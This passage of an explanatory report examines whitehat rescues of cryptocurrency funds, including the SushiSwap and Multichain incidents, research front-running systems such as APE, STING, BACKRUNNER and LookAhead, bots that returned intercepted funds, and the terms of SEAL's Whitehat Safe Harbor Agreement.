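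The two sides disagree about what he knew when he acted. Sushi says its developers answered his report after 20 minutes, and that he made his attempt shortly after learning they were already dealing with the flaw. In Haig's account, he tried to reach the team and heard nothing for several hours before he acted. Both accounts could be partly true if he had tried other channels before Immunefi. The difference affects how much blame he deserves, because a researcher has some reason to act alone if he thinks nobody is responding, but very little if he knows a team is preparing a rescue.

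Sushi accepted "complete accountability" for the incident, and most of the lessons it listed were about its own mistakes. It had rushed the contract through its audit, launched it on many networks at once, and included no way to pause it. It had also asked users for unlimited approvals and left the contract out of the bug reward program. That omission is why Immunefi closed trust__90's report.

The two sides had similar views on what should happen next time. Sushi wanted rescuers to be certain of what they were doing and to wait for a project's approval. trust__90 called for clear policies on when a rescuer should exploit a flaw and an exact procedure to follow. He added that exploiting a flaw is usually wrong. Projects later began to give rescuers formal permission in advance.

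### Would the bots have found the flaw anyway?

Someone would probably have found the flaw before long, since the code was public and HYDN and trust__90 had both discovered it within about 12 hours of the launch. Apparently no one had exploited the contract during the few weeks it was on Arbitrum for testing and audits before the launch, but this is only weak evidence that the flaw was hard to find, because a thief had little to gain until SushiSwap's website began asking users for approvals.

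The bots needed a transaction to copy, and there is no sign that any of them had used this flaw before trust__90 did. A human thief might have found it that night, but only by acting before 0xSifu canceled the approval or HYDN was ready. 0xSifu had already promised to cancel, which takes a single transaction. So although the flaw might well have led to a theft eventually, trust__90's attempt was very likely the reason this wallet lost so much money that night. Even a short delay would probably have saved most of the money.

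HYDN's own rescue would also have carried some risk. Its first successful transaction would have shown others how to use the flaw, and HYDN had thousands of wallets to protect across several networks. But it could have used a private route and started with the wallet that held most of the money, so that it had to race for only the smaller balances.

### Multichain, January 2022: a warning that started a race

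Mercer told Blockworks that what had happened at Multichain a year earlier was a reason to avoid a public warning. A warning might seem safer than any rescue because users can protect themselves and nobody else has to move their money.

Multichain was a service for moving tokens between blockchains. Like SushiSwap, it had a flaw that let attackers take tokens from anyone who had approved its contracts. According to Revoke.cash, the security firm Dedaub reported the flaw privately on January 10, 2022, and Multichain announced it on January 17 and urged users to cancel their approvals. Attackers began emptying wallets right away.

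A warning of this kind gives attackers and users the same information, but attackers can act on it faster. They learn which contract to examine and roughly what to look for, and once one of them works out the details, others can copy the method. But each user has to see the warning, understand it and send a transaction to cancel the approval. The thefts continued for days while Multichain repeated its appeals. The Defiant's *Multichain Recovers Some Stolen ETH After Hit by $1.9M Exploit* reports that the total stolen rose from 445 to 602.7 ETH in two days. Revoke.cash puts the final total at about $5.5 million, of which the victims recovered roughly half.

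Rescuers, including BlockSec, also joined this race, but it was not always clear who was a rescuer. According to Halborn, a security firm, one person who claimed to be a white hat returned about $1 million but kept 62 ETH, then worth about $150,000. Tal Be'ery, ZenGo's chief technology officer, told Motherboard that Multichain had "mishandled this situation."

The timing suggests that the announcement set off the thefts, since the flaw had apparently gone unused during the week when only a few people knew about it. This does not show that Multichain should have stayed silent, because some users must have canceled their approvals in time thanks to the warning, though the money this saved is hard to count. Without a way to pause the contract or a rescue that covered every wallet, silence would have left all users exposed for as long as the flaw stayed secret.

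As a compromise, Sushi's developers had privately warned the user with the most to lose. This did not alert attackers, and only one person had to act. It was possible because the developers happened to recognize the user's address, but they could not have identified the owners of most of the other wallets. Sushi put the ability to pause first among its lessons, because a pause would have protected every user at once without waiting for any of them to respond.

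## Research systems that copy attacks in order to rescue funds

The bots at SushiSwap took most of the money by copying a rescuer. A defender can use the same method against a thief by copying the pending theft, getting the copy executed first and returning the money. OfficerCIA, a pseudonymous security researcher, proposed this in 2021, and BlockSec put it into practice. *Your Exploit is Mine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) credits BlockSec with saving about $3.8 million from one attack in 2022. According to *BACKRUNNER* (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024), BlockSec's bot had rescued more than $15 million by 2024.

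Other companies followed, and the conference slides for *Your Exploit is Mine* name five that were working on such systems by 2023. In *A Robust Front-Running Methodology for Malicious Flash-Loan DeFi Attacks*, two employees of Canada's central bank worked with Deng, Zhao and colleagues on a system that watches pending transactions for attacks and tries to get ahead of them.

Three research systems, APE, STING and BACKRUNNER, provide detailed evidence on how well copying works. Each takes someone else's attack and produces a version that pays a different recipient.

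### APE: what a miner could copy

*The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) presents APE, a generalized front-runner built to find out how much a more capable copying bot could earn. APE takes a pending transaction and the contracts it uses and, if copying is possible and profitable, produces a new transaction that earns the money for APE's operator. It can often get past the protections that traders and thieves add to their contracts to stop simple copying. But it always needs a transaction to copy, unlike the AI agents that can now find flaws by themselves.

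The study assumes that the operator is a miner, who sees every pending transaction and decides the order within a block. A miner does not have to outbid anyone, and a failed attempt costs nothing because the miner can test a copy privately and leave it out of the block if it fails. Ethereum no longer has miners, so the closest equivalent now would be a large block builder.

Qin and colleagues replayed transactions from August 2021 to July 2022 on Ethereum (431 million) and BNB Smart Chain (2.4 billion), a cheaper network that runs the same kind of contracts. Copying would have earned $149 million on Ethereum and $43 million on BNB Smart Chain. A simple copier that only replaced addresses would have earned about $14 million and $13 million, respectively.

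The researchers then examined the 100 most profitable transactions that APE could copy on each network. They found 13 known attacks on Ethereum, from which APE could have taken $73.7 million, and 22 on BNB Smart Chain, worth another $22.4 million. Qin and colleagues report that APE could have front-run these 35 attacks in real time.

The claim that APE works "in real time" is based on a separate speed test. APE prepared copies of live pending transactions for 26 days on Ethereum and 14 on BNB Smart Chain, but the team sent none of the copies. A copy took 0.07 seconds on average, and on both networks more than 99% were ready before the next block arrived. The computers in this test did not belong to a miner and received no private transactions. APE did not intercept any attack in practice, so the claim about the 35 attacks is based on a replay, a speed test and the assumption of a miner's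 powers.

The replay also revealed five unreported flaws that could have cost users $31.5 million. Most of that money had passed through one contract that let any caller choose who received its deposits. By the time the team found these flaws, the contracts no longer held any money. The team tried to warn the owners through a blockchain messaging service, but all of them were anonymous.

### STING: countering an attack that someone has spotted

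STING, the system described in *Your Exploit is Mine*, starts from an attack that other software has identified in the public mempool. It traces what else the attacker prepared and produces a counterattack that takes the same money for the defender. The counterattack must execute before the original attack, so STING usually has only a few seconds.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues collected 86 attacks, nearly all from 2021 and 2022. They set aside 24, most of which involved stolen keys or fraud by a project's own team, because copying the transaction would not help in those cases. In replays of the other 62, STING countered 54, meaning it captured everything the attacker had taken. A general front-runner countered only 12, largely because almost all the attackers had added some protection against copying by bots, as rescuers were also doing by then.

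In five of the eight failures, the attack needed transactions in several blocks, whereas STING puts its whole counterattack into one. The other three attacks required cryptographic proofs tied to the attacker's account, which STING could not reproduce.

The 54 attacks had caused losses of about $1.5 billion, but $900 million of that came from one 2018 incident involving a token called Beauty Chain. The number of attacks countered is therefore a better measure of STING's ability than the total in dollars. The 54 attacks also include the bots' thefts at Bancor in 2020, which copied a rescue.

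STING's main method took a median of 0.29 seconds. Its slowest run took 8.5 seconds, which left little of Ethereum's 12-second interval for identifying the attack and delivering the counterattack. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did not test the identification step or run STING against live attacks. They acknowledged that STING could not stop attacks sent privately, and suggested that Flashbots might cooperate with defenders to block them.

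### How many attacks are visible in advance?

Most attacks turned out to be private. Shou and colleagues ran a defense based on STING for more than six months on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain and concluded that it rarely worked. To find out why, they studied 158 transactions from 54 attacks between January 2023 and May 2024, each of which caused losses of between $100,000 and $200 million. They compared their own records of pending transactions with those of Blocknative, a company that monitored the mempool worldwide.

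Only 17 of the 158 transactions were publicly visible before they executed. Bots intercepted 18, saving less than $31.5 million, or 8.7% of the total losses. At least one intercepted transaction must therefore have been missing from the public records. The study does not explain this, but a builder or another party with access to private transactions could have copied it.

In *LookAhead*, Ren, He and colleagues (2024) examined 142 attacks on Ethereum and found that 80 of them (56%) involved private submission. The share rose from 44% in the first half of 2022 to 78% in the second half of 2023, which suggests that attackers changed their habits quickly. STING may have done worse in practice than in replays partly because of this change, since many of the replayed attacks dated from 2021 and 2022. But in a replay, the defender can also see attacks that were not public at the time.

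Neither count goes beyond May 2024. Ordinary trades have since moved to private routes as well, so defenders have probably not regained the ability to see pending attacks. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) still lists private submission among the main obstacles to stopping attacks in real time.

A private attack may occasionally become public by accident, for example when a block containing it is dropped. Heimbach and colleagues found that 62% of the private swaps exposed in dropped blocks later appeared in the public mempool before they executed. Since early 2025, some bots have attacked swaps that were visible only in the dropped block. A defender could likewise copy an exposed theft, but cannot rely on such accidents.

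### The $3,000 bait

Even when an attack is public, a defender has to compete with other bots. In September 2023, Shou and colleagues set up a deliberately flawed contract on BNB Smart Chain. They put $3,000 of assets in it, attacked it themselves with a public transaction, and recorded what the bots did.

At least six bots tried to get ahead of the attack. They made 189 bids in less than 600 milliseconds, raising the price they offered per unit of gas from 10 to 60,000 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of a unit of the network's currency). By the end, about 80% of the money went to paying for priority, and less than $500 worth of assets was left for the winner.

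The winning bots in the *Flash Boys 2.0* auction and in Manuskin's experiment gave up a far smaller share of their gains than in the invented bidding example. The bait test came much closer to that example.

The 80% comes from a single trial with a small sum on one network, so it is not a general rate. But the same study found that in the 17 publicly visible attacks, more than 30% of the rescued money went to fees and payments to builders. Builders also received a large share at SushiSwap, and bots bid against each other again over the sBOLD vault in November 2026.

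Shou and colleagues describe the last $500 as "rescued", which assumes that the winner would have given it back. The six bots may have included both rescuers and thieves.

### BACKRUNNER: acting before and after the attack

Shou and colleagues concluded that a defender should avoid the race over the attack transaction. They built BACKRUNNER to act at two other times.

BACKRUNNER can act before an attack because most attackers first put a contract of their own on the blockchain and use it to carry out the attack later. It examines new contracts, and if one contains most of an attack, it tries to work out the rest and take the money before the attacker does. In this case it works from the attacker's contract, so it does not need to see the attack transaction, which may be private.

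BACKRUNNER can also act after an attack, because by then the transaction is public. It looks for money that the attacker left behind and for other contracts with the same weakness. This can save more money than stopping the first theft. In an attack on a project called INS20, the first thief took only $2,000 and later ones took more than $692,000. In the 2023 attacks on the exchange Curve, the first cost $11 million and later ones on similar contracts cost more than $60 million.

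Later work supports the idea that attacks are often repeated. In *GenDetect*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that over 69% of the attacks they studied closely resembled earlier ones. They counted more than 750 repeats in three years, with losses of about $2 billion. Some came within hours of the original, but others came more than a year later, which left the owners plenty of time to fix the flaw themselves.

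BACKRUNNER depends on two assumptions: that attackers leave enough time between preparing and acting, and that the first attack does not take everything. Like STING, it excludes stolen keys and fraud by insiders. Shou and colleagues give three kinds of figures for how much it could save, which are easy to confuse:

| Kind of result | Before the first attack | After the first attack |
|---|---|---|
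| Estimate for a perfect copier | over $115 million | over $246 million |
| Replay of past attacks | $114 million | $296 million |
| Live, produced automatically | $3.4 million in 8 rescues | $620,000 in 18 rescues |
| Live, adjusted by hand | none | $7.2 million in 2 rescues |

The estimates assume software that can turn any attack into a rescue instantly. In 50 of the 54 attacks, the attacker's contract was on the blockchain at least one second before the attack, and such software could have used that time to attempt a rescue.

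In the replays, BACKRUNNER had to produce the copy itself, and it did so before the first attack in 38 of the 54 cases. In 33 cases, it produced a rescue worth more than $1,000 from money still at risk after the first attack. The $296 million exceeds the perfect copier's total because the replay also counts money that later attackers never took. Over $160 million of the $296 million came from one case, the lending service Euler. The main replays ran on a cluster with 1,024 processor cores, whereas each of the three live bots had 192. Replays also cannot show how rival bots or the attackers would have responded.

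The live results are much smaller, at 28 rescues worth $11.2 million. Two rescues that the team adjusted by hand account for 64% of the money. The other 26 brought in about $4 million, and the 18 of them that followed an attack rescued small sums belonging to more than 8,100 victims. BACKRUNNER missed one chance to act before an attack because of a bug, and skipped 17 chances after attacks because it lacked the computing power.

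The paper says this took two months in its summary and conclusion, but one month in its list of contributions. According to the section on the live test, the system ran in December 2023 and May 2024, so two separate months is probably correct.

The team says it returned everything it rescued. It first tried to contact a project's developers and went ahead only if they gave permission or had not replied within two hours. One of the researchers also checked each rescue that followed an attack before it was sent, so "automatic" describes only how the software produced the copy.

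Many attackers wait less than two hours between preparing and attacking. The eight rescues before an attack would have required either a quick reply from the developers or an attacker who waited unusually long, and the paper does not report how long each rescue took. If the two-hour rule applied every time, it would rule out many of the rescues counted in the replays.

Ten of the 14 authors listed a company as their affiliation (Fuzzland, Ironblocks or Semantic Layer Labs). Fuzzland was among the five security companies in the STING slides, and such a company can attract customers by reporting a large rescue total. Ohio State University's *Counterattacking Smart Contract Exploits* lists commercial applications for the STING technique, too.

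### The same tool for thieves and rescuers

All three systems produce a working attack, and the operator decides who receives the money. The experimental results therefore apply to both theft and rescue, because a copy that earns a thief $1 million would also let a rescuer save $1 million.

In its replay, APE could have copied known attacks on Ethereum consisting of 29 transactions, and the senders of 12 of these claimed to be rescuing the money. An operator who copied all 29 would have taken money from rescuers as well as thieves. The rescuers had sent ten of the 12 privately, which would have hidden them from ordinary bots but not from a miner who received them.

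These systems also put legitimate traders at risk, because they can wrongly flag a trader's transaction as an attack and copy it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that such false alarms do little harm because the copy usually fails. For instance, someone who copies a lottery claim without holding the winning ticket gets nothing. They accept that a very profitable trade between exchanges could be an exception, but say the defender could return the money.

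But the APE study suggests that this exception is common. Of the 100 most profitable transactions that APE could copy on Ethereum, 55 were trades that exploited price differences or sold off the collateral behind loans. Together they were worth $8.7 million, much less than the attacks. A defender who copied everything profitable would often take money from people who had stolen nothing. To return it, the defender would have to decide case by case whose profit was legitimate.

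People were already copying attacks for their own gain when these papers appeared. According to Shou and colleagues, the first well-known case was an attack on a project called AES in December 2022. They withheld some details of BACKRUNNER to make it harder for attackers to evade. Withholding details does less to prevent someone else from building a similar system and keeping the money, especially since a paper that reports success also shows that such a system would be profitable.

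Rescuers have no lasting technical advantage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note that another bot could copy STING's counterattack, and they expect an arms race. A rescuer's main advantage is help from people a thief cannot easily approach, such as the owners or a cooperative builder. Qin and colleagues suggest that miners could intercept thefts in exchange for a reward, but they do not work out how large the reward would have to be to persuade a miner not to take the whole sum.

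### Warning the owner instead

Software can also examine an attacker's contract and warn the owner of the threatened contract, without copying the attack. If the owner can pause the threatened contract, the money stays where it is and nobody has to race the attacker for it. A thief has little use for a pause, so this defense does not have the same dual-use problem as copying attacks.

LookAhead uses a new contract's compiled code and some facts about how its creator paid for it to predict whether someone built it for an attack. Ren and colleagues collected 375 attack contracts from 2020 to 2024. In over 60% of cases, the attack came at least 100 seconds after the contract appeared, and more than half of the contracts revealed the address of their target. LookAhead took about 11 seconds on average, which was quick enough in 92.8% of cases.

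LookAhead also did well on contracts newer than those used to train it. About 93% of the contracts it flagged were attack contracts, and it caught 87% of all the attack contracts in the test. The team then ran it on Ethereum for 23 days, in August 2024 and early 2025. It examined 23,463 new contracts and flagged 129, of which 26 took part in attacks that cost more than $150,000. It had flagged all but two of those 26 before the attack began. It also caught all four relevant attacks that security companies reported in that period, though some smaller ones may have gone unnoticed.

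Only 20% of the live warnings were confirmed as attacks, compared with 93% in the earlier test, mainly because attacks were much rarer in the live test. It had about one confirmed attack contract for every 900 new contracts, compared with roughly one for every 40 in the team's data. At the earlier test's false alarm rate of 0.16%, 23,000 harmless contracts would produce about 37 false alarms, more than the number of confirmed attacks. The live test produced 103 unconfirmed warnings. Some of these may have been for attack contracts that nobody used, since 67 of the 129 flagged contracts showed no further activity in the following two weeks.

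A person checking warnings can manage this, because it comes to fewer than six a day for all of Ethereum. Software that pauses contracts automatically would act on about four unconfirmed alarms for every confirmed attack. Even so, a needless pause usually does much less harm than a successful theft. The warnings would also be spread over many projects, so each project might seldom have to pause.

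Newer detectors score better, but on easier data. *SEASONED* (2025) made almost no errors on a set of 359 attack contracts and 1,196 harmless ones, a far higher proportion of attacks than on the live network. When the researchers altered their representation of the contracts to imitate an attacker avoiding detection, SEASONED caught only about half of the attack contracts in the hardest tests. *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) reports that its detector can miss an attack whose harmful part is in a different contract.

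Owners can also look for known weaknesses before anyone prepares an attack. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares a project's code with code involved in past attacks. In the paper's example, two projects on BNB Smart Chain, Utopia and FFIST, contained the same faulty code. An attacker exploited Utopia on July 20, 2023, and FFIST suffered the same attack seven hours later. The system identified 98.55% of the attacks in a set of 207 past incidents, and 14 of 17 in a separate test on attacks meant to be new to it. A match gives the owner time to fix the contract or move the money, though a thief could run the same comparison to find targets.

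These warnings help only if someone can act on them. In July 2023, Conic Finance lost more than $3 million to an attack sent privately. The attacker's contract had been on the blockchain for 36 seconds, with its target's address visible in it, and Conic's contract had an emergency shutdown that could have blocked the theft. Software can raise an alarm in 36 seconds, but a person can hardly read it, judge it and respond in that time. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* reports that most projects have no way to pause their contracts.

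## Bots that intercept a theft, and the rules for returning the money

Bots can act within a few seconds, when a person has no time to respond. In September 2026, a bot known as Yoink got ahead of an attacker in the middle of an exploit and took about $7.7 million in rsETH, a token that Kelp issues to people who deposit ether with it. Yoink paid a builder about 18.93 ETH, roughly $51,000 at that month's prices. That is less than 1% of what the bot took, whereas builders received nearly half of the money lost at SushiSwap, so Yoink probably had little competition.

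Kelp then froze the receiving address for 24 hours. This made sense even if the operator meant to return the money, because Kelp could not tell that from the transaction. The operator of a generalized front-runner may learn only afterwards that a profit came from a theft. The interception is a rescue if the operator then returns the money, and a second theft otherwise. It is unclear whether Yoink's operator returned the tokens, so this interception cannot yet count as a rescue.

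### Operators who gave the money back

In April 2023, the operator of the bot c0ffeebabe.eth returned more than 300 ETH to Sushi after the bot intercepted a theft. That July, attackers exploited a compiler bug to empty trading pools on the exchange Curve. The bot got ahead of one attacker and took about 2,879 ETH, worth $5.4 million, which the operator sent to Curve within about a day.

In August 2024, a bot took about 4,000 ETH and $2 million in a dollar-backed token from the Ronin bridge, a service that moves tokens between Ethereum and a network built for games. A faulty upgrade had weakened the bridge's checks on withdrawals. The total, about $12 million, was the most that the bridge allowed in one withdrawal, and Ronin's team paused the bridge before anyone could take more. The team negotiated with the bot's operator, promised to cover any shortfall, and paid a $500,000 reward after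 the operator returned the money.

In January 2026, another bot got ahead of an attacker at Makina, an investment service. The bot's operator appears to have returned about 920 of roughly 1,020 ETH and kept the remaining tenth as a reward.

White's *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets* describes an October 2026 theft from NEAR Intents, a service for swapping tokens between blockchains. The service halted operations after the theft. The next day, it posted addresses for returning the money and told the attacker, "We have identified you, sir." A day later, the attacker sent everything back with a message admitting to being in the wrong, and NEAR Intents ended its investigation.

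| Case | Who took it | Taken | Returned | Reward | Time to return | What prompted the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, 2023 | Bot | $5.4 million | All | None known | About a day | Apparently the operator's own decision |
| Ronin, 2024 | Bot | $12 million | All | $500,000 | About a day | Talks with Ronin's team |
| Makina, 2026 | Bot | About 1,020 ETH | About 920 ETH | About 100 ETH | Days | Apparently a 10% reward |
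| NEAR Intents, 2026 | Thief | $3.8 million | All | None known | About two days | A threat to expose the thief |

The owners at NEAR Intents did as well as those at Curve and better than those at Makina, even though they were dealing with a thief. Whether money comes back therefore depends heavily on whether the holder expects to be found. The operator of a well-known bot has used the same addresses many times and has a business to protect, so keeping stolen money is riskier for them than for an anonymous thief with a new address. But someone returned the money in all these cases, so they do not show how often operators keep it.

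The rewards ranged from nothing to about 10%, and at Ronin the two sides discussed terms while the operator held the money. An operator who holds the money can demand more, and a well-meaning rescuer does not know beforehand whether the owners will pay or sue. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit group of security researchers, wrote an agreement to settle these questions before an attack.

### Why the Security Alliance wrote an agreement

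The idea came from an August 2022 attack on Nomad, another bridge. According to Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* (2024), more than $186 million went to over 300 addresses. Early members of Security Alliance, including samczsun, helped Nomad recover $38.8 million from white hats who had taken money to protect it.

Security Alliance's later explainer, *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor*, says that other white hats watched for hours because they had no legal protection. Nobody can know how much they would have saved. People who acted without such protection returned about a fifth of the money, so legal risk did not deter everyone. But it would deter the more careful rescuers, including those who work for companies with lawyers, and leave rescues to people who worry less about the consequences.

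The group's answer was the Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement. A project adopts it in advance as a public offer to anyone who follows its terms. A rescuer accepts the offer by carrying out a rescue, without having to sign anything or contact the project first. The rules below come from *Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement & Related Materials* (2023), a draft that includes edits up to September of that year. Each project can change the terms, and the rescuer is responsible for knowing the current version.

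### When a rescuer may act

The agreement covers only an "urgent blackhat exploit". A harmful attack must have already started and still be a threat, or be "highly likely" to start imminently. The attack must also be likely to cause losses very soon, and the rescuer must be confident that reporting the flaw through a normal bug bounty would not protect the money. Someone who finds a flaw that no one is exploiting or about to exploit has to report it.

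The draft's plain-English summary is stricter than the contract, allowing a rescuer to finish the process only after someone else has triggered the threat. The contract takes precedence, so a rescuer may act on an attack that has not begun. With permission given in advance, the team behind a system such as BACKRUNNER would therefore no longer have to wait up to two hours for developers to reply.

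It would not settle whether an attack is coming. An alarm alone from a system such as LookAhead, most of whose live warnings went unconfirmed, would hardly make an attack "highly likely". A rescuer who acted on a false alarm would have no attack to interrupt and might be the first to show others that the flaw could be used.

Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* gives rescuers a practical test of whether an attack is active. If a person has time to study and understand the attack, it is probably not active, and anyone with time to build a counterattack has time to contact the group's emergency line, SEAL 911. Taken literally, this means few human rescuers could act, and it favors software that is ready before the attack starts. The test fits Nomad poorly, because the thefts went on for hours and people had time to understand the flaw and use it. Under the contract's own broader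 definition, an attack that lasts for hours remains active throughout.

To be permitted, a rescuer must also have relevant experience and reasonably expect to reduce the total loss. The draft's summary also rules out sending a rescue through a public mempool, where others could front-run it. trust__90's attempt at SushiSwap would probably not have qualified, because it was public and no theft was under way.

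### Bots that rescue by accident

A bot cannot read an agreement or intend a rescue, so the draft has separate rules for what it calls generalized arbitrage bots. It calls an operator a "retrospective whitehat" if they discover that their bot took part in an exploit and then try to return the money, even if they did not intend a rescue when the bot acted. The money must reach the project as soon as is reasonably practicable after the discovery, and no more than 72 hours after the exploit.

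The limit runs from the exploit, not from its discovery, so an operator who doesn't check the bot for three days misses the deadline. This gives operators a reason to monitor their bots and prevents them from holding the money for weeks while claiming not to have noticed. Kelp's freeze lasted 24 hours, so an operator who had to wait out a similar freeze would still have two days to return the money.

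The draft is less clear about what the operator gets in exchange. The reward goes to an "eligible whitehat", but the definition of that term leaves out bot operators, even though other clauses describe how an operator can carry out an eligible rescue. A project that wants operators to return money should state in its own terms whether they qualify for the reward, because an operator who doubts that the agreement applies has less reason to come forward.

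The definition of a bot may also be too narrow. It covers software that watches nearly all transactions in a mempool. A bot that intercepts a privately sent attack may not fit, because it probably learns of the attack from a builder or a service that shares transactions.

### Where the money goes, and when

Before an attack, the project publishes an asset recovery address. Rescuers must send all the rescued money there, unless the project lets them deduct their reward first. Having a published address spares rescuers the identity checks that the Lien group had to make. Under the draft, rescuers should check the address in both the project's published terms and a registry on the blockchain.

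Under the draft, a human rescuer has no fixed deadline but should transfer the money as promptly as reasonably practicable. A rescuer who cannot do so within six hours must tell the project why and confirm that the money is still coming. The Security Alliance's explainer now gives a limit of 72 hours for everyone. The draft recommends, but does not require, notifying the project before the rescue if doing so would not endanger it.

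The rescuer may deduct the costs of the rescue, including fees and money lost to other bots, but must make every effort to keep them low. This lets a rescuer use the money at stake to outbid thieves, as in the invented example earlier. The reward is a share of what remains after those costs. In that example, at a rate of 10%, a rescuer who bids 1 returns 99 and earns 9.9, while one who has to bid 91 returns 9 and earns 0.9. Higher bids therefore leave less for both the owners and the rescuer. A rescuer who faces many rivals still has a reason to keep bidding, since a small reward is better than none.

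### The reward

The default reward is 10% of the dollar value of the recovered money at the time of the rescue, and a project can set another rate or a maximum. Each rescuer is rewarded only for the money they recovered themselves. The draft gives the project 15 days after the first transfer to pay, and the rescuer may take a dispute to arbitration.

Three projects all set the reward rate at 10%, but their other terms are quite different. ENS's *[EP 6.19] [Executable] Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, from the organization that runs a system of readable names for Ethereum addresses, limits the reward to $250,000 and requires rescuers to identify themselves. Inverse Finance's *Safe Harbor Agreement* allows up to $1 million and lets rescuers stay anonymous. Lido, which kept its share of the SushiSwap fees in 2023, now offers up to $2 million for rescuing money taken from Lido itself.

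The maximum reward matters most in large thefts. A rescuer who returned $7.7 million, the sum that Yoink took, would earn $770,000 under Lido's or Inverse's terms but $250,000, or about 3%, under ENS's. For $100 million, even Lido would pay only 2%. Such rewards may be generous for a few seconds of a bot's work, but they are small compared with the sum the operator would give up. In the largest cases, fear of prosecution probably does more than the reward to persuade an operator to return the money.

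ENS and Lido also require the rescuer to return everything before receiving a reward. This protects the owners from a rescuer who keeps too much, but the rescuer has to trust the project to pay. Where a project lets the rescuer deduct the reward before returning the rest, the draft requires the rescuer to disclose the address holding the reward and leave it there while the project checks the amount.

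### What the legal protection covers

If a rescuer follows the rules, the project and its users give up their right to sue over the rescue and agree not to complain to the authorities about it. In return, the rescuer gives up claims against them, except the claim to the reward.

Getting thousands of users to make this promise is difficult. Many of these projects are DAOs, organizations whose token holders make decisions by voting, and it is often unclear whether a DAO is a single legal person. The agreement therefore relies on three forms of consent: a vote by the DAO, a contract signed by the project's security team, and terms of service on most of the websites through which people use the project.

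According to the draft, these steps may not bind everyone. If a court finds that a DAO's vote cannot bind all its members, the agreement applies only to those who voted for it or otherwise consented. A user who reached the contract directly, rather than through one of the websites, could argue that they never agreed to anything. The waiver applies only as far as the law permits, so a user could still sue a rescuer who moved their money.

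The agreement does not bind governments, so a prosecutor can bring charges even if every owner is grateful. Pettigrove and Bacina, two lawyers who wrote about the launch, say the agreement reduces the risk of criminal prosecution. That is reasonable, because it is harder to call an act unauthorized when the owners authorized it in advance, but courts in different countries may give that consent different weight.

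The draft denies protection to rescuers who are negligent as well as those who are dishonest, to people under US sanctions, and to anyone already facing legal action over another blockchain exploit. Someone who breaks the agreement may have to compensate the owners. The project first decides whether the rescuer complied. A rescuer who disagrees must normally go to confidential arbitration in Singapore, where the loser pays most of the costs. A rescuer would find it hard to do this while staying anonymous.

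A separate organization, the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, pays legal fees for researchers who qualify. Even with a waiver, a rescuer who would win in court may not be able to afford the case.

### Adoption and use

DL News counted 12 projects using the agreement on September 1, 2025, with $20 billion in deposits. Lido's token holders later voted to join, adding another $26 billion, according to DL News' *Lido DAO secures $26bn by adopting Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement*. By 2026, Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* listed 29 adopters but only "$20B+" in protected assets, and the group's explainer gives $16 billion. These totals rise and fall with cryptocurrency prices, so the number of projects is a better guide to adoption. The exchanges Uniswap and Balancer are among the 29 adopters, but most projects that hold users' money have not joined.

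The agreement's actual use is harder to measure. The Security Alliance says that its emergency line and the wider white hat community have helped projects recover more than $150 million from live attacks, but that figure does not separate rescues made under the agreement from those made without it. The returns at Curve and Ronin happened without it, since Curve's came before the agreement's public launch in February 2024 and Ronin's followed direct negotiations.

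Rescuers also still act in cases that the agreement may not cover. In September 2026, thieves exploited old approvals from users of Magic Eden, a marketplace for NFTs (tokens that represent unique items, such as digital art). A researcher known as 0xQuit led a rescue that took control of 23,155 NFTs, worth more than $5.7 million by 0xQuit's estimate. White reports that 0xQuit promised to return them once their owners had canceled the approvals. The flaw was in a payment system that Magic Eden had stopped using in late 2024. It affected listings on the company's marketplace for Ethereum and compatible networks, which Magic Eden had closed earlier in 2026.

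A retired contract like this can still spend users' tokens, as Lien's could in 2026, but its builders may have no reason to adopt an agreement for it. Even a project that has adopted one may have left its old contracts off the list of those rescuers may act on. Rescuers are therefore most likely to lack standing permission for the contracts that receive the least attention.

### Does a standing reward invite staged rescues?

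The main argument for standing permission is that an attack can be over before a rescuer finds anyone to ask, and that negotiating afterwards gives the person holding the money the stronger position. The Security Alliance adds that a project has little to lose, because a thief would otherwise take everything. In its explainer, it describes the worst outcome under the agreement as the same as the present situation.

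But the reward might also tempt someone who finds a flaw to attack the project from one address, "rescue" the money from another, and collect 10%. The agreement denies the reward to anyone who triggered the attack, but creating a new address is free, and two addresses controlled by one person can look unrelated. ENS requires rescuers to identify themselves, which makes this scheme riskier. Inverse allows anonymous rescuers, which makes it easier but also attracts people who would not give their names.

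The Security Alliance recommends setting the maximum rescue reward at or below what the project pays for reporting a flaw. Suppose a flaw threatens $20 million and the project pays $500,000 for a report. If the maximum rescue reward were $2 million, a dishonest finder could earn $1.5 million more by taking the money and claiming to have rescued it than by reporting the flaw. A maximum of $500,000 would remove that extra gain, and the finder would risk prosecution and losing the money to another bot that takes it first.

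This works only if the limit applies to the whole incident. If it applied separately to each rescuer, one person could pose as several and collect it several times. Lido and ENS prevent this by capping the combined reward for all rescuers at the maximum for one. The comparison also assumes that the project would have paid for the report. As trust__90's closed report at SushiSwap showed, a bug reward program may not yet cover a new contract. The finder then has nothing to gain from reporting the bug but could earn a reward by staging a rescue.

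A low maximum reward discourages staged rescues, but it also gives honest rescuers less reason to build systems that can respond to large attacks, and bot operators less reason to return large sums. A project cannot set different rewards for staged and real rescues, because the money at risk is the same in both. Since operators at Curve and Ronin returned everything for little or nothing, the lower limit seems safer.

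The objection about ransom concerns payments that the agreement does not cover. In October 2026, someone exploited the project Cysic and created 10 million of its tokens without permission. Cysic offered to let the recipient of the proceeds keep 30.652 ETH if they returned the other 275.872 ETH within 72 hours. *Cysic Offers 30.652 Ether (ETH) Bounty for Return of Exploit Proceeds*, from EconoTimes (2026), puts the share at about 10%. A rescuer under the Safe Harbor Agreement would typically receive the same share and have the same time to return the money.

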